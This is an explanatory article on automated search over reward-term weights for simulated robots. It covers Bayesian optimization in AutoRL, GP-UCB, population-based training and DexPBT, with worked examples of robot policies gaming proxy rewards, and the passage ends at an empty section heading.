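# Automated search over reward term weights, from Bayesian optimization to language-model reward writing

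## Weighted reward terms and the search that sets them

Automated reward tuning uses a search program to choose the reward function from which a robot learns. In simulation, the reward usually has many terms, each with its own weight. Engineers have mostly set these weights by hand, training a controller, watching it move, changing a weight and training again. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 poll by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners surveyed reported designing rewards by manual trial and error. It presents a system in which a language model writes the reward code. Other systems use Bayesian optimization, evolutionary algorithms, populations of policies that train side by side, or coding agents that run the whole cycle of training and revision.

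### How a simulated robot learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network that maps observations to actions. At each time step the robot acts, the simulator computes what happens next, and a reward function turns the result into a single number. The return is the sum of those numbers over an episode, which ends when the robot falls or time runs out. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that lead to higher returns more likely. Most work on reward tuning uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and changing the policy by a limited amount.

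In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal this way to follow velocity commands over slopes and stairs. The policy received the body's velocities, the direction of gravity, joint positions and velocities, its own previous actions and 108 measurements of the terrain. Fifty times a second it output a target position for every joint, and a simpler controller converted the targets into motor torques. Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's simulator, ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once on one graphics processor, and each copy took 24 steps between policy updates. Training took 1,500 updates and less than 20 minutes. The copies took about 147 million steps in total, equivalent to 34 days of walking for a single robot.

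The reward in this study was a weighted sum of nine terms. A reward term is one measurable quantity, such as how closely the robot follows the commanded speed or how much torque its joints use, and the weight is the number that multiplies the term before the terms are added up. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), which uses NVIDIA's newer simulator Isaac Lab, divides such a sum into a task component, for following commands, and a style component, for everything that makes the motion smooth and safe. Two locomotion papers of 2026, *HORIZON* (2026) and *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), list 14 and 16 terms. Some of the terms recur:

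| Term | What it rewards or penalizes | Rudin and colleagues | *HORIZON* | *Isaac Sim-to-Real* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | following the commanded speed and direction | 1 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Angular velocity tracking | following the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Feet air time | longer steps | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Vertical velocity | bouncing | −4 | −2 | no such term |
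| Action change | jerky commands | −0.25 | −0.02 | −1.5 |
| Joint torque | effort | −0.00002 | −0.0002 | −0.0005 |

The columns are not directly comparable because terms with the same name can have different formulas. For example, *HORIZON* subtracts 0.5 seconds from each step's air time, while *Isaac Sim-to-Real* subtracts 0.175. The table still suggests why tuning is slow. The weights have no natural scale, and nobody can predict from them how the robot will move. Within the 2021 study alone they differ by a factor of 200,000, partly because the terms have different physical units. Rudin and colleagues found that their policies always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or with the body too high or too low. Tuning the weights fixed these problems. The tuned weights worked unchanged on a sister robot and on an ANYmal with an arm on its back, but the smaller Unitree A1 needed lower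 torque penalties and the two-legged Cassie needed an extra term.

Trying every combination is also impractical. Five possible values for each of nine weights make 1,953,125 combinations, which would take one graphics processor about 74 years at 20 minutes each.

### One optimization inside another

Write φᵢ for the reward terms and wᵢ for their weights. The reward at a time step with state s and action a is

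r(s, a; w) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₙφₙ(s, a)

and the return of a policy π, averaged over episodes, is

J(π; w) = w₁Φ₁(π) + w₂Φ₂(π) + … + wₙΦₙ(π)

where Φᵢ(π) is the total of term i that the policy collects in an episode. (PPO also discounts later rewards slightly, which the formula leaves out.) Training solves the inner problem, with the weights fixed:

π*(w) = the policy π that maximizes J(π; w)

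Tuning is the outer problem. It needs a second number, F, that grades the finished policy:

w* = the weights w that maximize F(π*(w))

The inner loop is one full run of reinforcement learning. The outer loop proposes a candidate (a set of weights or a reward program), trains a policy with it, measures the selection score F, and uses the result to choose the next candidate. Papers also call F the fitness, task objective or meta-objective. No formula connects w to F, so evaluating a candidate requires training with it. In practice, PPO only approximates π*(w), and the approximation depends on the random seed.

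*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the formal statement of the outer problem, using a search over reward functions to explain where an animal's rewards come from. Given a learning agent, a set of possible reward functions, a distribution of environments and a fitness function, the optimal reward is the one whose agent reaches the highest expected fitness. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes the search for a reward and the agent's own learning as two nested searches. Later authors, including Ma and colleagues, call this the reward design problem and credit it to Singh and his co-authors.

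One of the 2009 experiments is a small example of weight tuning. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of time steps at which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that outperformed the best reward function ignoring thirst penalized being thirsty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, and only a narrow band around that value worked. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the agent avoided thirst but ate too little.

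A limited learner can achieve higher fitness when trained on a different reward than when trained on fitness itself, because it needs feedback along the way. For the same reason, robot engineers add terms for foot clearance or body height instead of rewarding the robot only for reaching its destination.

### Return, selection score and the behavior wanted

The return J, the selection score F, and the desired behavior are distinct but easy to confuse. During training, the policy maximizes J under one particular w. The outer loop maximizes F across candidates. The desired behavior is what the engineer would approve of on seeing the robot, and neither formula includes it.

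Singh and colleagues define success as fitness, so there is no gap between F and the desired behavior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead describes a designer who has a true reward in mind but may make mistakes when writing a proxy for it. In its running example, the designer's training maps contain no lava, so her reward has no entry for lava, and the robot later drives through it. A robotics team can make such mistakes in two places, because people write both the reward terms and the selection score.

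### Walk, lunge or stand

Suppose a robot's reward is distance minus w times energy, and training can produce only three behaviors. Walking covers a distance of 8 and uses 4 units of energy. Lunging, a violent leap that ends in a fall, covers 10 and uses 12. Standing still covers no distance and uses no energy. The engineer wants the robot to walk.

| Behavior | Return | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
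|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 8 − 4w | 7.6 | 4 | −4 |
| Lunge | 10 − 12w | 8.8 | −2 | −26 |
| Stand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lunging beats walking when 10 − 12w > 8 − 4w, which means w < 0.25. Walking beats standing when 8 − 4w > 0, which means w < 2. The policy therefore lunges when w is below 0.25, walks between 0.25 and 2, and stands still above 2.

If an outer loop chooses w and scores each candidate by distance alone, any w below 0.25 scores 10 and any w from 0.25 to 2 scores 8, so the search picks a weight that produces the lunge. An engineer who guessed w = 1 would have done better, because that weight produces walking. If the score instead counts distance only when energy is at most 5, the lunge scores 0 and the search picks a weight that produces walking.

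These failures occur at two levels. In policy-level gaming, a policy earns a high return without the behavior the designer wanted. The lunge at w = 0.1 and standing still at w = 3, where the best available return is 0, are both examples. Policy-level gaming is a special case of what *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In search-level gaming, the outer loop picks a candidate whose policy has a high selection score without the behavior the designer wanted. The search on distance alone does this when it settles on w = 0.1. Improving the inner loop would not help, because PPO has already optimized the reward that the weights define.

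Both unwanted behaviors also occur with real robots. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent with many penalty terms that may learn to ignore the velocity command and stand still. The paper's remedy is to multiply all the penalties by a factor that rises from zero to one during training, a method borrowed from *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019). The fact that this helps shows a limit of the toy case, because it means a policy can fail to learn walking even when walking is the best behavior under the final weights. Presumably this happens because an untrained robot that flails is penalized for the energy it uses and gets nowhere.

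*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar lunge. The robot had six seconds to reach a target and earned its task reward only at the end of the episode. When the rewarded period was too short, the policy learned to jump or lean toward the target at the last moment. This has no consequences in simulation, where the episode resets, but would crash a real robot. The final design used a rewarded period of a full second, so the robot had to come to a stable stop. Because discounting gives later penalties less weight, the policy also learned to wait and then sprint, so the team added a penalty for waiting far from the target. Fixes like this tend to add reward terms, each with its own weight.

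### Three ways the search goes wrong

A search over weights can fail because the score omits something that matters, because the score is noisy and the search picks the luckiest run, or because the score changes with the weights being tuned.

A reward for distance alone leaves out energy use, and the energy limit only partly fixes this. Any limit from 4 up to just under 12 selects walking, but a limit of 12 allows the lunge again. Below 4, all three behaviors score zero and the search cannot tell them apart, so the engineer must already know roughly how much energy a good walk uses. The limit also constrains only energy, so it can miss other faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If the toy case allowed such a slide, with distance 9 and energy 4.5, it would pass any limit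 of 4.5 or more and outscore walking. With a weighted energy penalty, the policy would slide at every weight between about 0.13 and 2, and no value of w would produce walking. Only a new term, such as a penalty for contact between the legs, could bring the walk back, and a search over weights alone cannot add one.

Rudin and colleagues found in the 2022 work that changing the random seed alone could make a training run fail. If the outer loop trains each candidate once, its ranking reflects both the quality of the weights and the luck of the seed, and the more candidates it ranks, the more the winner is likely to have benefited from luck. Training each candidate several times reduces this problem but multiplies the compute required. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) lists seed variance and the compute needed for repeated full training among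 the practical obstacles to automating reinforcement learning in general.

A score that changes with the weights is the least obvious of the three, and it is an easy mistake to make because every training run already reports the return. Suppose the outer loop ranks candidates by return. At w = 1 the best policy walks and earns 4, and at w = 0 the best policy lunges and earns 10, so the search turns off the energy penalty. Any penalty has this problem, since raising its weight can never increase the best available return. Multiplying all the weights by ten would also raise a positive return tenfold without changing how the robot moves. A fair comparison requires F to be the same function for every candidate.

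### Why the outer loop became affordable

None of this was of much practical use while one inner loop took days. Rudin and colleagues (2021) list earlier walking policies for four-legged robots that took 12, 82, 88 and 120 hours to train. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) notes that OpenAI used almost 30,000 processor cores to train a robot hand on a Rubik's Cube. The delay came largely from moving data between ordinary processors, which ran the physics, and graphics processors, which ran the neural network. Isaac Gym keeps physics, rewards and learning on one graphics processor. The paper reports training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with the older arrangement, with times of 20 seconds for a simple simulated ant, four minutes for a humanoid and under two minutes for ANYmal.

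Training a hundred candidates one after another would take 500 days at 120 hours each, but only about a day and a half at 20 minutes each. Rudin and colleagues named automatic tuning as one possibility opened up by this speed. But a few hundred runs are still a tiny fraction of the two million in the grid above, so much depends on how the outer loop chooses which candidates to train.

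## AutoRL: Bayesian optimization of reward weights on simulated walkers

Google's robotics group was among the first to use a general-purpose search program to choose reward weights, in a system it named AutoRL. The two AutoRL papers date from 2018 and 2019, before Isaac Gym, when a single candidate could take half a day of computing. The system is dated but still a useful example of weight search, because the later study had only three or four weights to set per task and ran every search once with each of two selection scores.

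### Weights for a robot that drives through offices

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal that might lie around a corner (the point-to-point task) and to drive along a list of waypoints (the path-following task). The robot sensed its surroundings with a laser scanner that measured distances along 64 beams. It learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as speeds and turning rates.

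The team wanted to maximize a simple score. A point-to-point episode scores 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and a path-following episode scores the fraction of waypoints reached. These scores are sparse because a robot that drives at random rarely reaches a goal or waypoint, so the team used them only in the outer loop and trained the robot on a weighted sum of denser terms. The point-to-point reward had six terms: a penalty per step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and a bonus for arriving.

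The search had two phases because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. First the team fixed the neural network's layer sizes and trained 1,000 policies, each with its own reward weights, ranking them by the sparse score. Then it fixed the winning reward weights and varied the layer sizes, ranking policies by their return. Returns were comparable in this phase because every candidate had the same reward weights. The weakness is that the second phase optimizes the reward chosen in the first, including any flaws.

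Within each phase, the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES) proposed the settings. It samples settings from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the settings that scored best.

The winning weights are hard to interpret as priorities. In the point-to-point task, the arrival bonus got a weight of 16.08 and the collision term 0.12, while in path following the collision term got 34.16. A robot that crashes presumably also misses its arrival bonus, so the 0.12 weight understates the full penalty for crashing.

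In three office buildings not used in training, the AutoRL path-following policy succeeded 98.7% of the time, against 88.3% for a hand-tuned policy and 80% for the best method without learning. The hand-tuned policies had learned to twirl, alternating between forward and reverse, although the scanner did not cover the area behind the robot. The AutoRL policies drove smoothly forward, even though the sparse score did not require it. On a real Fetch robot, the AutoRL policy followed an 80-meter path three times without a collision.

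In the point-to-point task, AutoRL's selection score in training was 0.90, against 0.54 for hand tuning, but its success rate in the new buildings was only slightly higher, at 89% against 86.5%. The goal radius, the distance within which the robot counts as having arrived, may explain part of this difference, because AutoRL tuned it along with other parameters. If the score used each candidate's own radius, as the printed formulas suggest, a wider radius would raise the score without any change in the driving. AutoRL chose a goal radius of 1 meter, four times the goal size that the paper gives for the task. For the waypoints it chose 0.37 meters, barely more than the robot's width. Chiang and colleagues instead interpret the tuned waypoint radius as reflecting what is feasible for that particular robot, and they found that path following worked well only when the search included such parameters.

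Training the 1,000 policies took 12 days, with 100 running in parallel for about 12 hours each. Faust and Francis (2019), in *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning*, report that this used 5 billion samples, equivalent to 32 years of driving at the robot's five decisions per second.

### Reweighting rewards that experts had already tuned

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) then applied the idea to four benchmark tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ant is a four-legged body, and Walker2D is a two-legged figure confined to a plane. The humanoid figure has to run in Humanoid and get up from the ground in Humanoid Standup. People had already carefully chosen the weights in the standard rewards for these tasks, so those rewards were a strong baseline for the search.

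The search kept the terms of each standard reward and changed only their weights. The terms are an achievement term (forward speed, or height for Standup), a penalty for effort, a penalty for hard impacts and a bonus for staying alive. Walker2D has no impact penalty, so it has three weights instead of four. The search could not add terms, and Ma and colleagues later criticized this whole family of methods for that restriction.

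The team ran each search with two kinds of selection score. One was a simple task metric, distance traveled for the three walkers and height for Standup. The other was the standard return, which the finished policy collects under the original, expert-chosen weights. With the second score, the policy trains on one weighting of the terms and the outer loop grades it on another, following the same logic as Singh and colleagues' grid world.

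A sparse score would not have worked here. For Standup it would be something like "the torso reaches 1.4 meters", and few policies reach that height. Most stall at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 meters, where they have probably learned to sit up or to rise onto one knee. A sparse score would give all of these policies the same failing value, so comparing them would not guide the search. The navigation study avoided this problem because some of its goals were close and easy enough for even a mediocre policy to reach.

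For every task and score, the team trained up to 1,000 policies, 100 at a time, and graded each one over 50 episodes. It did this with two learning algorithms, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC reuses old experience and so needs fewer steps. It trained each policy for 2 million steps, while PPO took about 20 million on the two simpler tasks and 158 million on the two humanoids.

AutoRL was compared with two baselines, both trained on the standard reward. One used default learning settings, and the other used the same search service to tune learning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the discount factor. AutoRL kept the default settings, so the study compares tuning the reward with tuning the learning hyperparameters. It did not tune both together, which later researchers did.

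### How a Gaussian process picks the next weights

AutoRL picks its first 100 reward-weight settings at random, then uses a Gaussian-process bandit, a form of Bayesian optimization, to choose each new one. The paper's title refers to evolution, and Faust and colleagues call AutoRL an evolutionary layer and speak of a population, but no candidate is a mutated copy of a parent.

Bayesian optimization is a way to choose experiments when each one takes a lot of time or computation. The program keeps a statistical model that predicts the score from the reward weights, and updates it after every training run. Querying the model takes a fraction of a second, so the program can compare thousands of settings before training with one for hours.

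A Gaussian process is a model of this kind. It starts from an assumption about similarity, written as a function k(w, w′) that gives the correlation between the scores of two weight settings. The correlation is near 1 when the settings are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. Once some trials have finished, the model gives a bell curve for the score at any untried setting w. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, state its mean and variance:

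μ(w) = k(w)ᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(w) = k(w, w) − k(w)ᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ k(w)

Here y is the list of scores so far, k(w) lists the correlations between w and each setting already tried, K holds the correlations among the tried settings, I is the identity matrix, and ν² is the variance of the noise in a score. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores, in which scores from settings similar to w count for more. The variance is largest far from past trials and shrinks near them.

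With only one finished trial, the formulas reduce to arithmetic. Suppose scores have a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the first trial scored 1. A nearby setting with correlation 0.9 to the first then has a predicted mean of 0.9 / 1.25 = 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.59. A distant setting with correlation 0.1 has a predicted mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation just under 1.

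Then the program needs a rule for choosing. Srinivas and colleagues analyze one called GP-UCB, for Gaussian process upper confidence bound:

next w = the setting that maximizes μ(w) + √β · σ(w)

The multiplier √β sets how much uncertainty counts in a candidate's favor. When √β = 2, a candidate with a predicted score of 50 and a deviation of 2 has an upper bound of 54, while one with a predicted score of 45 and a deviation of 10 has an upper bound of 65. The second candidate therefore gets the next training run. If the model then revises its estimate for that candidate to 47 with a deviation of 3, the bound drops to 53 and the first candidate gets the following run.

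In the one-trial example, the same rule picks the distant setting, which has a bound of 2.07, over the nearby one, at 1.91. A first score of 2 instead of 1 would be high enough to keep the search nearby, with bounds of 2.63 for the nearby setting and 2.15 for the distant one.

Srinivas and colleagues explain why the formula needs both the predicted mean and the deviation. If the search always picks the highest predicted mean, it tends to get stuck on a minor peak. Always picking the largest deviation ignores the scores already observed, so the search explores the whole landscape evenly and wastes runs on regions that are clearly bad.

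They also prove that, under GP-UCB, the average shortfall from the best possible score shrinks toward zero as trials accumulate. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of weights grows. For the similarity function that Google's search service now uses, the bound on the shortfall with four weights is proportional to T^(−0.1) after T trials, ignoring constants and logarithms. A thousand trials would only halve it. With nine weights, as in the ANYmal reward of Rudin and colleagues, a thousand trials would cut it by about a sixth. Real searches can do far better than this worst-case bound, but the bound itself gives little reason to trust them.

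The proof also assumes that the score changes smoothly with the weights, but the scores of trained policies may not. In the toy case of walking, lunging and standing, with the limit on energy, the score jumps from 0 to 8 as the weight passes 0.25. With one trial on each side of that jump, a smooth model would predict something like 4 in between, a score that no weight produces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the current version of the service in *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* and justify their model by noting that users' objectives are commonly smooth in this sense, but that needs checking for reward weights.

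The service is called Vizier, and Google has used it to tune more than 70 million objectives. When 100 trials run at once, the textbook rule can propose nearly the same setting again and again because it ignores the 99 trials still training. In the 2024 version, Song and colleagues compute the mean from finished trials only, but include unfinished trials when they compute the deviation. They can do this because the variance formula does not use the scores y, so the program can calculate how much a trial will reduce uncertainty before the trial ends. They use a multiplier of 1.8, which they call relatively large. By itself, this multiplier would send many early trials to the corners of the search space, where uncertainty is highest, so they at first confine the search to the neighborhood of points already tried. Faust and colleagues used an earlier version, and their paper does not give its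 multiplier.

### What the search gained

With SAC, AutoRL beat hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks. With PPO, it did so on Walker2D and Humanoid but not on Ant or Standup. The pattern was the same for both kinds of selection score. Tuning either the reward or the hyperparameters beat the default settings.

The margins were mostly small, but on Humanoid with SAC and distance as the score, AutoRL improved on hyperparameter tuning by 489%, which means nearly six times the distance. The paper's next sentence gives a 64% improvement "on Humanoid" without naming the algorithm or the baseline. The algorithm may be PPO, since the preceding sentences compare it with SAC, but anyone quoting the 64% should say that the paper doesn't specify either.

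Some of the winning rewards produced policies that performed poorly for a long time and peaked only late in training. Faust and colleagues suspect that the baselines had got stuck in poor solutions that the AutoRL policies escaped. If they're right, a search that stops slow candidates early to save computing would throw away some of its best ones.

The paper's introduction warns that a humanoid trained on distance might game that objective by flailing its arms or rolling along the ground. A search scored on distance could have reduced the effort penalty to zero, but for Humanoid with SAC it ended with an effort weight slightly above the speed weight. The search on the standard return ended with an effort weight about two thirds of the speed weight. A running humanoid loses distance when it falls, unlike the lunging robot in the toy case, so the distance score already penalizes falls. The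 effort penalty may simply have made learning easier.

### The humanoid that stands up and falls over

The result was different on Humanoid Standup, where Faust and colleagues write that the policy tuned on the standard reward ended up in "a jumping and falling loop", while the policy tuned on height rose steadily to just above kneeling. They call the task only "Humanoid" in the main text, but only Standup was scored on height, and their appendix describes the loop under that task, for SAC.

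According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* documentation, which describes the current version of the benchmark, the goal is to make the humanoid stand up and then keep it standing. Neither policy did both. The policy in the loop was the only one in its comparison that fully stood, but it could not stay up, while the other policy stayed up without ever fully standing.

The standard reward makes the loop easy to understand. At every step, it equals the torso's height divided by 0.05 seconds, plus a constant, minus small penalties for effort and impact. With every joint at full force, the effort penalty is 0.27 per step, which raising the torso by less than 1.5 centimeters would offset. No term specifically penalizes falling, and the episode never ends early. A humanoid that stays crouched at 0.75 meters receives about as much reward as one that spends half its time at 1.4 meters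 and half at 0.1, because their average heights are equal.

The tuned weights for the two SAC searches are consistent with what the videos show:

| Weight in Humanoid Standup (SAC) | Tuned on standard return | Tuned on height |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Effort | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Impact | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Staying alive | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Behavior in the videos | stands, falls, stands again | steady crouch |

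The search on height penalized impact about four times as heavily relative to height, which gives a policy an incentive to stay low and still. The survival bonus shows why such numbers should be read cautiously. The episode never ends early, so every policy collects the same bonus and its weight should not affect which policy is best. Yet across the four Standup searches, two with SAC and two with PPO, the weight was 0.86, 0.97, 0.50 and 0.02.

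The loop, in which the humanoid keeps falling over, is not a clear case of search-level gaming, because the search on the standard return apparently didn't produce the highest standard return in that condition. Faust and colleagues graded each policy on the score it was not selected for, and they report that the search on the standard return produced the highest standard return in 13 of 16 conditions. (Four tasks and two algorithms make eight, and the paper doesn't explain the other eight.) They name three cases in brackets, evidently the exceptions, and one of them is Standup with SAC, the condition that produced the loop. AutoRL had beaten hyperparameter tuning on the standard return there, so the higher score must have come from the height searches. The appendix describes the SAC policies from those searches as crouching, too.

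If the brackets do list the exceptions, the standard return scored a crouch above the loop, yet the search meant to maximize that return still produced the loop. The search was then partly responsible, because it either found a worse setting than was available or trained a good one with an unlucky seed. The loop still counts as search-level gaming, as does the crouch that won on height. But a humanoid that stood up and stayed standing would have beaten both on either score. The scores ranked the best behavior correctly but were poor at ranking the mediocre ones, which the search had to choose between.

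Faust and colleagues treat this as minor. In the appendix on cross-evaluation, they write that the two kinds of score perform similarly and conclude that a simple metric can replace a good deal of reward engineering. They attribute what the videos show to "differences in style". That seems a fair reading for the three walking tasks, but it is a strange one for Standup, where the robot's task is to stay on its feet.

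Later work on the same skill changed the reward and the training setup in ways that reweighting the benchmark's four terms could not. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across* (2025) notes that learning from scratch on the ground can produce violent, abrupt motions that are unusable on a real robot. Its system, HoST, pulls the simulated humanoid upward early in training to help it explore, adds terms for smoothness and limits on speed, and trains separate value estimates for separate groups of reward terms so that no group dominates the others.

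Grading policies on a score they were not selected for is a good test, and it can catch a search that has exploited a quirk of one score, but it cannot catch a fault that both scores miss. Neither height nor the standard return counts falls, which were discovered because somebody watched the videos. The videos show that the loop happened, but the paper does not report how many of the thousand candidates behaved that way, or whether the same weights would produce the loop again under another seed. Each set of weights had one training run, and all 50 evaluation episodes used the same finished policy. Recording the number of falls per episode, or the share of the last few seconds spent above 1.2 meters, would have taken almost no extra work for each candidate. Either measure would have let the authors check whether the top-ranked candidates also stayed on their feet.

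## Population-based training: changing weights while the robot learns

AutoRL trained each policy from scratch under one fixed set of reward weights and kept only the best. Population-based training (PBT) also trains many policies, but it replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones partway through and changes the reward weights as training continues. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They wanted the speed of random search, which runs every candidate at once, while still learning from earlier runs as Bayesian optimization does. With enough processors to train all the policies in parallel, PBT takes no longer than a single training run.

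### Copy, change, keep training

The policies in a population are also called workers. Each has its own neural network and its own settings, such as the learning rate or, in robotics, the reward weights. Every worker repeats the same cycle until training ends:

1. Train the network for a while with the current settings.
2. Measure the score.
3. If the score is low compared with the other workers' scores, replace the network and the settings with those of a better worker.
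4. After copying, change the copied settings at random, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2.

The method suits reward tuning because the score can differ from the quantity that training maximizes. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem, maximizing 1.2 − (x² + y²), which peaks at 1.2 when x and y are both zero. The workers can measure this score but can train only on a weighted version, 1.2 − (h₁x² + h₂y²). Two workers start at x = y = 0.9, one with weights (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1), so each improves one coordinate and ignores the other. On their own, both finish with a score of about 0.4. If the worse worker copies the better one's position every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, the pair reaches the peak. Most of the gain comes from the copying, and the random changes add only a little.

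On DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game levels, population-based training with a population of 40 reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search with 40 workers. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results.

### A round with four workers

Suppose four workers train a walking robot whose reward is speed minus w times energy. All four are scored by how many meters the robot walks in 20 seconds without falling. At each checkpoint, the worst worker copies the best one and multiplies the copied w by 0.8 or 1.2.

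| Worker | w at the start | Score at checkpoint 1 | New w | Score at checkpoint 2 | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.25 | 7 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.96 |

C has the lowest score at checkpoint 1, so it copies B's network and B's weight of 1, which the random change lowers to 0.8. By checkpoint 2, C has overtaken B and D is last, so D copies C's network and changes the weight from 0.8 to 0.96. If D has the best score when training ends, its network will have trained under weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.96 in turn, and never under D's original weight of 0.25.

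The search has therefore found a schedule of weights, and 0.96 is only the last one. An engineer who trains a new policy at 0.96 from the start may get a robot that behaves differently. Jaderberg and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on DeepMind Lab by training from the start with the settings PBT had reached by the end, and the result fell short of the full PBT run. Those were learning settings, but the same caution applies to reward weights, since an early weight affects which gait the network learns first. To reproduce a policy, an engineer has to trace its line of copies back through the population and replay every weight in order.

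### DexPBT: robot hands that pick up, throw and turn a block

In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) used PBT to tune reward weights on a much harder problem. They simulated a robot arm with a four-fingered hand, 23 joints in all, in Isaac Gym. For some tasks, a single policy controlled two of these arms, each with its own hand. The robot had to hold a block at a target position, throw it into a container, or move it through a series of target positions and orientations (the reorientation task). An episode ended at the first failure or after 50 successes in a row.

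The robot earns reward in stages, first for bringing its hand closer to the block than it has been so far in the attempt, then for lifting the block, then for bringing the block closer to the target than before. It also gets one-time bonuses for completing the lift and reaching the target, and a penalty for fast joint movement. Because only new progress earns reward, a policy can't collect it by hovering near the goal. The stages don't overlap because, if lifting and approaching the target were rewarded at the same time, the policy might slide the block to the edge of the table nearest the target and never pick it up. The team closed these loopholes by choosing the form of the terms before any search began.

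PBT then changed five reward coefficients during training, along with PPO settings such as the discount factor. The table gives the best worker's final values in one run on two-armed reorientation.

| Coefficient | Initial value | Final value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand approaches block | 50 | 74.8 | 1.5 |
| Lifting the block | 20 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| Bonus for completing the lift | 300 | 414.4 | 1.4 |
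| Block approaches target | 200 | 263.5 | 1.3 |
| Bonus for reaching the target | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | 1.3 |

All five coefficients rose. PBT could not change the penalty on joint speed, so that penalty became about a quarter smaller relative to the success reward. One worker from one run can't show whether selection favored this change or it happened by chance. But the score that ranked the workers did not include speed or force, and Petrenko and colleagues warn that their policies move aggressively, at the limits of the robot's capabilities, and could damage real equipment.

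As in any search over weights, each worker has its own coefficients, so their returns aren't comparable and ranking them requires a separate score. Petrenko and colleagues favor a separate score for a different reason. It lets the outer loop optimize the final goal directly while the inner loop balances the denser terms.

The number of consecutive successes would be the obvious score, but it isn't comparable across workers either. Untrained policies almost never place a block within 1 centimeter of a target, so in the two precision tasks, holding and reorientation, each worker starts with a tolerance of 7.5 centimeters. The tolerance shrinks by 10% each time a check finds that the policy has passed three successes. Workers that still have a loose tolerance find successes easier to get. The score therefore combines the tolerance ε, in centimeters, with the number of successes N:

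score = (7.5 − ε) / 6.5 + 0.01 N, while ε is above 1

score = 1 + N, once ε has reached 1

A worker with 20 successes at 7.5 centimeters scores 0.2, one with 3 successes at 4.25 centimeters scores 0.53, and one with 3 successes at 1 centimeter scores 4.

Every 20 million simulation steps, the program sorts the workers by this score. The top 30% continue unchanged. The middle 40% keep their networks but change their settings, and the bottom 30% copy a worker from the top group and then change the copied settings. Each setting has a 20% chance of being multiplied or divided by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5. Copying begins only after 200 million steps, because otherwise copies of "one particularly lucky seed" could fill the population. Workers with new settings get 50 million steps to adapt before PBT acts on them again.

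Each worker simulated 8,192 robots on its own graphics processor. In the main comparison, 8 workers trained for 5 billion steps each, which took about 30 hours for one-armed tasks and 40 for two-armed tasks. The baseline was 8 independent PPO runs on the same amount of hardware, and the team compared the best policy from each group. PBT did better on every task, and on three of them only PBT got beyond trivial performance. In one-armed reorientation, none of the independent runs reached the 1-centimeter tolerance. The best two-armed policy achieved almost 40 successes out of 50.

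Populations of 16 and 32 did even better on one-armed reorientation, and the best worker exceeded 42 successes. Each worker trained for 10 billion steps. At the team's reported simulation speed, the largest experiment would have taken about 55 hours on 32 processors.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from changing the reward weights. The population also tuned PPO's settings and copied networks between workers, and copying alone lets many workers benefit from one worker's lucky discovery. A run with the same population but fixed reward coefficients would have separated these effects, but the experiments did not include one.

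### From video games to robot benchmarks

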